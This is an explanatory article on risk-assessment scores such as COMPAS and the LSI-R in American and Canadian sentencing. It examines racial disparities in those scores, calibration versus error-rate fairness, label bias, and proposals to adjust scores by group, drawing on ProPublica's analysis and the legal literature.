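# Adjusting Algorithmic Risk Scores by Group in Criminal Sentencing: Law and Fairness

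## Risk scores in sentencing and the question of adjusting them by group

Judges in many American courts and some Canadian proceedings see a risk score before sentencing. The score is a number or category, computed from facts about the defendant, that estimates the chance of rearrest or reconviction within a set period. Some scoring tools treat groups unevenly, for example by wrongly labelling Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. A judge who knows this has to decide whether to discount the score when the defendant belongs to the affected group.

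Suppose a judge in Wisconsin is about to sentence a Black man who has pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer. The pre-sentence report includes a chart that rates, from one to ten, his risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. All three scores are high. The report also includes a list of cautions required by the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to one of them, some studies have raised questions about whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of recidivism". The judge cannot learn from this how large the error is, or whether this man's score contains any. The judge must still decide whether to treat an eight as a six, trust the chart a little less without putting a number on it, or ignore the caution.

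### What a risk tool is

Developers build a risk tool from the records of people whose later history they know. They gather data on large numbers of former prisoners, track them for years and see which traits go with further crime, as Humerick (2020) explains in *Reprogramming Fairness*. Such a trait is a risk factor. It has to come before the outcome and correlate with it, but it need not cause it, a point that *Assessing Risk*, an article for judges, makes explicitly. One of the first tools, from 1927, used twenty-one factors to predict success on parole and worked as a checklist, with one point for each factor that applied. In a typical modern tool the factors carry different weights:

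score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a recorded fact about the defendant, such as the number of earlier arrests, and each w is the weight given to that fact. Age usually has a negative weight, so an older defendant scores lower than a younger one with the same record.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) concluded in *Man and Machine*, a review of the empirical research, that most risk assessment instruments in use rest on older statistical methods. They could identify only one that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Race is not among the inputs. But Stevenson and Doleac (2019) note in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, that employment, housing and education correlate with race, and that the number of prior convictions may reflect how police and prosecutors treat different groups as much as it reflects crime.

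Developers convert the raw result into a form that judges can read quickly. On a ten-point scale, each point is usually a decile, or a tenth of some reference sample, so an eight means that the defendant ranks between the 70th and 80th percentiles of that sample, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. Many reports give only a category of low, medium or high risk. Someone has to choose the cut point, the score at or above which a defendant counts as high risk, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe that choice as normative rather than empirical. Lowering the cut point gives the high-risk label to more people who would not have reoffended, while raising it makes the tool miss more of those who would.

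The tools predict reoffending better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Researchers usually measure this by the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. For studies of sentencing tools with more than 500 people, the review reports values between 0.57 and 0.75. A high score is therefore fairly modest evidence that a person of any race will reoffend.

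### COMPAS and the LSI-R

Two instruments come up often in the legal and statistical argument. One is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the private company equivant, formerly Northpointe, which keeps the weights secret. COMPAS has risk scales, which predict reoffending, and needs scales, which help corrections staff plan treatment and supervision. People often confuse the two. Critics have described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but most of those items concern needs and are not used in the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The risk scores are based largely on criminal history, and to a lesser extent on facts such as drug use and criminal associates.

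The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) lists the inputs to the violence scale: a history of violence, age at first conviction, age at intake, failures to comply with supervision, and problems with education or work. The scale predicts arrest for a violent felony within three years. The current offence is not an input, because current violence has proved a poor predictor of future violence, so a man convicted of sexual assault sometimes scores low. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision will score medium or high even if he has never committed a violent offence.

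The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) dates from the 1990s and is one of the most widely used instruments in the world for sentencing and probation. It covers ten areas, including criminal history, education and employment, family, companions, drugs and alcohol, and attitudes. A probation officer fills it in, and many questions require judgement, such as whether the person has "some room for improvement". In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), Justice Dickson described a 20-year-old who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and whose score of 41 put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. Dickson also quoted the manual's statement that the instrument "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

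### How the score reaches the judge

In nearly every state, the officers who supervise people on probation and parole also investigate and write the pre-sentence report. This report is often the judge's main source of information on the defendant and the crime, according to O'Leary's *Supervising Sentencing* (2024). A typical report covers the offence, criminal record, family, education, work, drug use, mental health and finances, along with the relevant statutes and guidelines, according to *The First Step Act's Missing Prequel* (Whetzel, Anders and colleagues, 2025). A risk tool needs much of the same information. Michigan officers have completed a COMPAS assessment alongside every pre-sentence report since February 2014, largely to avoid interviewing the same person twice. Tennessee law requires the report to include the results of a validated assessment, according to the National Center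 for State Courts' *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (2011).

The states have made these scores advisory, so a judge may give a score little or no weight. The dispute is over whether a judge may do so because of the defendant's group.

Much of the evidence on risk scores comes from bail and applies only partly to sentencing. A bail court considers whether someone it has not convicted will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then. A parole board deals with a prisoner whom a judge has already sentenced. The instruments differ too. COMPAS has a separate pretrial scale, which its makers developed using data on 2,831 felony defendants from one Michigan county, according to Stanford Law School (2019). Michigan uses another version for prisoners who may be returning to the community. Critics faulted ProPublica's well-known analysis of COMPAS for using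 pretrial defendants.

Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist?* describes a further difficulty at sentencing. The score influences the sentence, and the sentence influences whether the person reoffends. If a woman with a high score is imprisoned until she is too old for crime, and a man with a high score gets drug counselling that works, neither reoffends, and both scores later look like errors. This makes it hard to measure how wrong the scores are for any group, and therefore to say how large a discount should be.

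### What risk has to do with a sentence

Detention before trial is supposed to be preventive, but a sentence has several purposes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists the usual four: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. Risk is clearly relevant to segregation. It is also relevant to rehabilitation because it helps a court decide who needs supervision or treatment and who would do better without it.

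The most attractive use of risk scores in sentencing is to keep people out of prison. Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines, and it did so to permit alternative sentences for the lowest-risk drug and property offenders, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. Some evidence suggests that custody can harm such people. A 2002 study of 13,676 offenders in Ohio, cited by the Michigan Department of Corrections, found that residential programmes raised reoffending among low-risk offenders and lowered it among those at moderate or high risk. But Virginia also used risk assessment to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

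Retribution rests on desert, the idea that punishment should fit the offence and the offender's blame for it. The chance of a future crime is therefore irrelevant, and no one should serve longer than they deserve because of it. Desert and risk scores can conflict sharply over age, because youth raises the score but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency, thinking the young less to blame. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin found that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS violence score, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018). In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were systematically more lenient with young defendants despite their high scores.

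The effect of lowering a defendant's risk score depends on how the court uses it. The adjustment can keep a defendant out of prison where a low score makes probation available, or prevent a longer term where a high score would permit one. It has little effect when the judge bases the sentence mainly on what the defendant deserves for the crime.

### What counts as an adjustment by group

A group-conditional adjustment, or discount, is a change to a score, its cut point or the weight a judge gives it, made because the defendant belongs to a certain group. Suppose a Black man and a white man have the same record, age and score of eight. A judge who treats the Black man's score as a six and leaves the white man's unchanged is making a group-conditional adjustment. A developer could also build the adjustment into the tool. Humerick proposes something of this kind, a race-conscious tool that would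 wrongly label Black and white defendants at equal rates. Michigan's COMPAS scales already use a version of the practice for sex, comparing men with men and women with women.

*Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing*, by Girvan, sets out a procedure in which an analyst looks for an unjustified gap between groups in past ratings, calculates the correction that would close it, and applies that correction to new cases. Girvan tested the procedure on judges' sentences in Oregon rather than on risk scores. In cases up to 2014, offenders whom officials had recorded as Hispanic had about twice the odds of going to prison as white offenders with similar offences and criminal records. Applied to later cases, the correction implied about 250 to 500 fewer prison sentences for this group, depending on the baseline. The procedure relies on the strong assumption that the gap comes from bias rather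 than from a real difference in what the rating is supposed to measure.

Other responses to the Wisconsin caution can look like group-based adjustment in a single case. A judge might decide that COMPAS is too crude or too opaque and give every defendant's score less weight. Or the judge might discount one defendant's score because of his own circumstances, for example if most of the arrests behind it led to no charge. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases for such individual reasons. If the judge would do the same for a white defendant with the same file, the adjustment is not group-conditional, even when the person who benefits is Black.

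Dropping an input such as employment is also not adjustment by group, because the same formula still applies to everyone. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson likewise distinguishes removing inputs that correlate with race from equalising predictions across racial groups, and both from abandoning the tools. Mayson thinks all three are superficial at best.

Three questions follow about a group-conditional adjustment: does it make the score more accurate, is it lawful, and is it fair?

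Whether adjusting scores by group makes them more accurate depends on why the groups' scores differ. The tools predict recorded events, usually arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant's score may overstate the chance that he will offend, and lowering it would make it more accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues from COMPAS data that fairness corrections can repair such distortions and need not reduce accuracy. If the records reflect a real difference in offending, lowering the score makes it less accurate.

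Adjusting a risk score by race may be unlawful even if it makes the score more accurate. American courts are suspicious of racial classifications by government, including well-meant ones. The Supreme Court of Canada, by contrast, has instructed judges to consider alternatives to imprisonment when they sentence Indigenous people. Nussbaum (2023), in *Risk's Relations*, describes Canadian judges holding the state responsible for whether its risk tools predict accurately for Indigenous offenders, in hearings that can end in indefinite detention.

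The white man with the score of eight gets no reduction, though his file is the same as the Black man's. He may object that this is unfair because he bears the consequences of an error he had no part in. The Black man's reduction is based on how the tool performs across a group, which may not be how it performed on him.

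## How a risk score can treat groups unevenly

Several different statistical findings are called bias. A tool can make more errors of one kind in one group, give scores that correspond to different reoffending rates in different groups, predict poorly for one group, or predict arrests that reflect uneven policing. These findings have different consequences for a judge considering whether to lower a score. People arguing over COMPAS in 2016 conflated some of them, and much of the later research has focused on distinguishing them.

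### ProPublica's study and the developer's reply

*Machine Bias* (2016), by Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, opens with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, had tried to ride off on a child's scooter and received a risk score of eight. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and received a three. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse theft. Two cases prove little, because any moderately accurate tool will rank many such pairs in the wrong order, so the reporters checked the scores of thousands of other people.

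ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Broward County supplied scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions. It calculated error rates from 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. It defined reoffending as a new arrest and charge within those two years, excluding traffic tickets, some local ordinance violations and arrests for failing to appear in court. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, but "high risk" in ProPublica's results covers both the medium and high groups.

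| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (share labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share labelled low risk among those who did) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (share who reoffended among those labelled high risk) | 63% | 59% |

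Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk by COMPAS, and three times as likely when ProPublica counted only scores of eight and above. ProPublica also cites a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre that found a similar disparity in another instrument, the LSI-R. Among 532 men in a work-release programme, the LSI-R wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men.

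Northpointe, the developer, replied by citing the last row of the table, which shows that roughly the same share of high-risk defendants of each race went on to reoffend. The label therefore meant about the same thing for everyone. Anthony Flores and colleagues also defended the scores, finding that COMPAS was calibrated, which means that a given score corresponds to the same observed rate of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked all of these claims on ProPublica's data and found them broadly right. The scores were approximately calibrated, the predictive values were similar at the cut points that mattered, and the error rates differed between races across the whole range of cut points.

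*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied a cutoff date and so kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so the racial gap in those rates that made the study famous remains.

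ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences, the level of the charge and whether they later reoffended. This analysis left out some factors that COMPAS uses, such as drug use and criminal associates, which may account for part of the difference.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used three methods that weight or match defendants so that the Black group and the comparison group have similar recorded characteristics. They estimated the remaining gap at 12% to 19%. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe it in one place as a gap in risk scores and in another as a gap in recidivism rates. If Black defendants get higher scores than others who are just as likely to reoffend, their scores are too high. But if they have higher recidivism rates than others with similar files,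 a score based only on the file would be too low for them, at least as a prediction of rearrest.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's whenever the groups have different base rates. The four quantities are tied together by an identity, in which p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value:

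FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To derive the identity, consider a group of n people, of whom np reoffend. The tool correctly labels np(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, so the number of false positives is np(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

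Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend (its PPV), and it fails to label 40% of the people who reoffend as high risk (its FNR). Half of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
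| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool labels the same share of reoffenders high-risk in both groups, and the label is right equally often in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B. More people in group A get the label, so more get it wrongly, and group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so those false positives are a larger share of them.

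When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool with the same PPV for both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both. This constraint explains much of the Broward gap. If Black defendants had had the PPV and false negative rate that ProPublica reported for white defendants, their higher base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the imbalance by choosing better weights while keeping the label's meaning the same for both races.

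### Unequal error rates with calibrated scores

Anyone with people's risk scores and later records can compare error rates across groups by sorting each group into the four combinations of label and outcome. The comparison is easy to misread because a false positive, someone labeled high risk who does not reoffend, may still have had a correct score. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of ten people has a 60% chance of reoffending and labels them all high risk. On average, four of them will not reoffend and will count as false positives, even though none of their scores was too high.

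A group with more people in that range will have more false positives, however accurate the estimates are. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) expect accurate scores to produce different error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups, and they conclude that such differences are a poor test for discrimination. A higher false positive rate for Black defendants is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a particular Black defendant's score should be lowered from eight to seven.

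The gap in false positive rates can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives a long sentence to everyone labelled high risk and a short one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Suppose high risk meant a year in prison and low risk meant probation. At the Broward rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in prison, on average, than white defendants. Judges do not follow scores this mechanically, and their discretion could shrink or enlarge the difference.

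More serious criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) looked only at defendants charged with misdemeanours and found that the gap persisted among people with similar numbers of prior offences. Someone might reasonably object to a system whose mistakes fall more heavily on members of one group who do not reoffend. But this objection concerns how errors are distributed, and lowering scores to meet it would mean choosing to give up some accuracy for a more even distribution.

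### Miscalibration

A risk score is miscalibrated when people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different groups. If 50% of white defendants with a score of seven reoffended but only 40% of Black defendants with that score did, the score would overstate Black defendants' risk, and lowering their scores would make them more accurate. Unlike a gap in false positive rates, miscalibration shows directly whether a group's scores are too high or too low.

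In the Broward data, COMPAS overstates risk in this sense for women (see the section on sex) but not for Black defendants. ProPublica itself reported that Black defendants reoffended at somewhat higher rates than white defendants in every risk category.

Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, used the same county's records to follow 8,690 defendants from their first release. They measured how long each person went without a new arrest, whereas most earlier studies recorded only whether one occurred within two years. They also accounted for people who returned to custody for other reasons, such as breaching probation. They then compared Black and white defendants within the low, medium and high COMPAS risk groups. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the race labels within each risk group 2,000 times and checked how often the shuffled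 data produced a gap as large as the real one.

In the medium and high groups, rearrest did not differ detectably between Black and white defendants. In the low group, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often than white defendants. The difference became detectable after about nine months and reached 6.5 percentage points. It also held among defendants with the same score, from one to four, so it cannot be due only to Black defendants having higher scores within the low group. After further adjustment for recorded characteristics, low-scoring Black defendants still had about a 25% higher rate of rearrest at any given time than low-scoring white defendants, with a plausible range of 9% to 43%.

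Black defendants' low COMPAS scores slightly underpredicted rearrest, so lowering them would have made the predictions less accurate. This is the opposite of the miscalibration most people have in mind when they call COMPAS biased. The study gives no reason to adjust high scores, which trouble sentencing judges most, in either direction. Han and colleagues suggest that worse access to housing, work and support after release may explain the gap. They also mention differences in enforcement. If the gap arose only because police watched Black defendants more closely, the low scores might have predicted their reoffending accurately.

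### Weaker prediction in one group

A tool can also be worse at telling who will reoffend in one group than in another. Researchers check for this by computing the area under the curve, or a similar measure of ranking, separately for each group. By this test, COMPAS performed about the same for both races. ProPublica found that it ranked pairs correctly 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Northpointe's earlier study had reported 69% and 67%, respectively.

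Overall accuracy looks less even across groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that a standard regression on the COMPAS data was 89% accurate for non-Black defendants and 81% accurate for Black defendants. But this comparison can mislead, because accuracy tends to be higher when one outcome is much more common than the other. If only one in ten people in a group reoffends, predicting that nobody will is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the people who do.

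Weak prediction makes a group's scores less informative, but it doesn't make all of them too high. Suppose that half of a group reoffends and that a tool cannot tell which members will. The best estimate for everyone in the group is then 50%, so a score that implies a 70% risk is too high and one that implies 30% is too low. A judge who learned this should move every member's score towards the group's average, which helps defendants with high scores and hurts those with low ones. ProPublica found a hint that COMPAS predicts less well for Black defendants. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

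A score can also be well calibrated and still predict poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If applicants of every race default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet a creditworthy person who lives in a poor area gets a bad score. A risk tool that omitted important information about the members of one group would have the same defect. The remedy is better information about each person, since subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's score would not help to distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people. Whether risk tools predict well enough for Indigenous offenders has been the central question in the Canadian litigation, which a later section covers.

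### Label bias

Every comparison so far has treated a new arrest as though it were a new offence. Label bias is the error that results when the recorded outcome, usually arrest, tracks actual offending differently in different groups. Imagine 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who use illegal drugs equally often, in a city where police arrest 300 of the Black defendants and 150 of the white ones. A tool that accurately predicts arrest would rate the Black defendants as twice as risky on average. It would pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrests, but its scores would still be too high for the Black defendants as estimates of their likely offending.

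To detect this problem, a developer needs evidence on offending from outside the tool's own records, such as surveys of victims, confidential surveys about people's own conduct, or police files on crimes that led to no arrest. The findings from such evidence differ by type of crime.

Arrest records appear to overstate Black people's share of drug offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey-based figures in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. They also cite estimates that Black and white people use marijuana at similar rates, while police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. Officers find most of these crimes by looking for them, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where they look and whom they stop.

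Violent crime is different because police mostly learn of it through reports and have less discretion about whether to act. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) calculated how often violent incidents led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

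| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For robbery and assault, arrests understate offending by Black people relative to offending by white people, mostly because arrest rates differ between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A tool built on statewide arrests would therefore tend to understate the risk of offenders from Memphis, whatever their race, and correcting by race would be a crude substitute for correcting by city.

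Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either explanation would suggest that arrest data are not a neutral record of crime. The data also exclude unreported crimes, and in 2019 only about two in five violent victimisations were reported to the police.

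Comparing arrests with victims' accounts avoids that last problem. In *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, a study for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Beck (2021) compared arrests with a national survey in which victims described their attackers. Black people made up 36% of both the offenders in serious nonfatal violent crimes and the people arrested for them. Hispanic people made up a larger share of arrests (21%) than of offenders in crimes reported to the police (12%), although victims may not always have known that an attacker was Hispanic.

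These results are hard to reconcile with a broader claim by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. They write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. For violence, they add, studies that control for social and economic conditions do not support the idea. But in 2018, Black people were 13% of the US population, and victims described 29% of violent offenders as Black. Poverty and neighbourhood may well explain the difference, but a risk score does not depend on the explanation. If the difference is real, reflecting it does not make the scores inaccurate.

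Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how much label bias affects risk scores. They used four tools to score people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. Among people matched by age, sex and arrests, Black people's scores were higher than white people's by only 0.5 to 2.8 percent of each tool's range.

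They then used national surveys to estimate the share of offences of each type that lead to an arrest in each group. They divided arrests by that share to estimate total offences, and distributed the unrecorded ones among the people in the sample. When they matched people on this fuller, partly simulated record, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points.

The estimate depends on applying national survey rates to a single county, and COMPAS was not among the four tools. If a similar figure held for COMPAS, it would be between half a point and one point on the ten-point scale. A judge who treated a Black defendant's score of eight as a six would correct by at least twice as much as this evidence supports.

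Better statistical methods may not solve the problem. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses simulated data in which police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another. Adding the neighbourhood to a model made it better at predicting arrests. Under some conditions it also made the model worse at predicting crime, because the model treated heavier policing as a sign of heavier offending. In those cases, a developer who tested the two models only against arrest records would choose the one that predicts crime less accurately.

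Label bias can therefore justify lowering one of a defendant's scores but not another. COMPAS shows Wisconsin judges a general score and a violence score on the same chart. The general score predicts new offences of almost any kind, including misdemeanours, and drug arrests probably inflate it for Black defendants. The evidence gives much less reason to think the violence score is inflated, and it may even be too low for robbery and assault.

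Only some findings described as bias imply that a lower score would be more accurate. A lower score would be more accurate if the group's members reoffend less often than others with the same score (miscalibration), or if arrests overstate what they have done (label bias). If the score predicts weakly for the group, improving accuracy means lowering high scores and raising low ones. Unequal false positive rates can occur even when the scores are exactly right. The Wisconsin report's caution that the scores may "disproportionately classify" minority offenders as higher risk could describe any of these situations.

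## Ways to adjust a score by group, and what each one changes

One way to adjust a score by group is to subtract points, as when a judge treats a Black defendant's score of eight as a six. Other adjustments change the cutoff for a high score, the formula that produces the score, or how much the score affects the sentence. Each adjustment has a different effect on who is labeled high-risk and how often that label is wrong. Some adjustments raise some scores and lower others.

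### Subtracting points

*Race-Based Remedies in Criminal Law* (Meyn 2021) makes the most detailed proposal for subtracting points, a "racial disparity cap." Under the cap, a county calculates each racial group's average risk score over some period. If a group's average is higher than the white average, the county subtracts the difference from the score of every member of that group before sorting people into low, medium and high risk.

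Meyn imagines a county where the average risk score is 5 for white defendants, 6 for Latino defendants and 7 for Black defendants. The adjustment leaves a raw score of 7.3 unchanged for a white defendant but lowers it to 6.3 for a Latino defendant and 5.3 for a Black defendant.

The county could apply the cap without knowing how the tool works, so the formula could be secret, as it is for COMPAS. The subtraction also varies from place to place. In Milwaukee County, police arrest Black residents for possessing marijuana at 3.2 times the rate for white residents, and in neighboring Ozaukee County, at 34.9 times. Meyn therefore expects a larger subtraction in Ozaukee. That may not happen, because the cap depends on the average score of the people who come to court. Repeated arrests raise a group's average by lengthening records, but arresting many people with no record lowers it, so the gap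 in averages is a poor measure of how unfair the policing is.

Subtracting points can also leave a defendant's rating unchanged. Milwaukee's pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, converts raw points for the risk of a new arrest into a rating of up to six, and anything from 9 to 13 points becomes a six. A defendant with 12 points would still be rated six after losing two, while a defendant with 10 would get a lower rating.

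The cap removes the whole difference between the group averages, so it makes scores more accurate only if all of that difference is error. Meyn explicitly assumes that racial discrimination explains any significant gap between white people and people of colour. Meyn's definition of discrimination includes biased stops, charges and sentences, and also the poverty that earlier discrimination produced. Meyn argues that the only other explanation would be that some races are biologically prone to do worse, which is false.

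A person can accept this argument without concluding that the scores are too high. Discrimination can raise a man's score in two ways. Police may arrest him for something they would have ignored in a white man, so his record overstates what he has done. Or discrimination may have left him without work in a violent neighbourhood, and he may really be more likely to offend as a result.

Meyn cites a study by Sara Jacoby and colleagues that compared recent firearm assaults in Philadelphia with a 1937 map of areas considered unworthy of investment, partly because of their residents' race. Those areas tend to have the most violence today. This is good evidence that racism helped cause the violence, but the violence is real, and a score that left it out would predict less accurately.

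Meyn also argues that courts should not count risks created by racism against a defendant. This is a moral claim, and a county could reasonably act on it, but the resulting score would no longer estimate the risk of reoffending. Meyn says the cap also brings a score closer to the true risk of reoffending, as opposed to the risk of getting caught. That would be true only if biased enforcement alone accounted for the whole gap.

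The evidence on arrests in the previous section does not support this. For robbery and assault, arrest records seem to understate offending by Black people relative to white people. The Harris County estimate, converted to a ten-point scale, was at most one point, half the two-point gap in Meyn's example.

Age also accounts for some of the gap, because COMPAS gives younger people higher scores. In the Broward County data used in *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024), Black defendants were 29.5 years old on average and white defendants were 35.2. The cap would treat this part of the gap as discrimination. It would also subtract two points from the score of a 55-year-old Black man, even though youth had not raised it.

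### Raising the cut point

A court can also leave everyone's score unchanged and use a higher cut point for one group. In an example from the essay *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, a white defendant counts as high risk from a score of six and a Black defendant only from a score of eight. This labels the same people high risk as subtracting two points from every Black defendant's score and using a cut point of six for everyone. With separate cut points, however, the judge still sees a Black defendant's original score of seven rather than an adjusted score of five.

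The two-group example from the previous section shows what happens to the errors. Suppose the high-risk label covers two bands, each with 250 people from group A and 150 from group B. In the upper band 68% of people reoffend, and in the lower band 52%. The court raises the cut point for group A only, so group A members in the lower band lose the label.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
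|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 250 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 16% | 17% |
| Reoffenders without the label | 200 | 330 | 120 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 66% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 68% | 60% |

Of the 250 people in group A who lose the label, 120 would not have reoffended and 130 would have. The false positive rates of the two groups now nearly match, but two measures that were equal before now differ. The tool misses 66% of group A's reoffenders and 40% of group B's, and the high-risk label is right more often in group A. In group B, 150 people keep the label although their risk is 52%, the same as that of the 250 people in group A who lose it.

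Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) point out in *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* that developers seldom build any fairness rule into tools that forecast reoffending. Much of the evidence on the drawbacks of such rules therefore comes from researchers who apply them to old records. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) tested separate cut points for each group this way, again using data from Broward County.

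Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured as an equivalent number of violent crimes. Detaining the defendant has a net benefit of p − c. A court therefore gets the largest total benefit by detaining everyone whose p is above c and releasing everyone else. This rule doesn't depend on race, so the same cutoff applies to every group.

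If the court also insists on equal false positive rates, or on detaining the same share of each race, the best rule is a separate cut point for each group. Any other rule would detain some people while releasing riskier members of the same group, and the court could do better by swapping them.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" measures how fairness rules affect public safety, using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. The paper's own risk model, built from the county's data without race, ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, with an area under the curve of 0.75 against 0.73. Every rule tested detained 30% of defendants, about the share COMPAS rates medium or high risk. The paper repeats the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, setting the cut points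 on 70% of defendants and testing them on the rest.

With a single cut point, the rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Removing these differences had the following drawbacks compared with the single cut point.

| Rule | Detainees whom the single cut point would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
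|---|---|---|
| Same share of each race detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Same share of each race detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures probably apply less directly to a judge's discount than they seem to. Because the total number of detainees was fixed, the rule had to detain a lower-risk defendant, typically a white one, for every higher-risk Black defendant it released. A judge who discounts one defendant's score does not imprison another to keep the total constant. The percentages therefore measure the effect of exchanging detainees, not of leniency alone. They also come from pretrial release decisions rather than sentencing. However, the outcome was arrest for violence, so label bias is unlikely to account for much of the effect.

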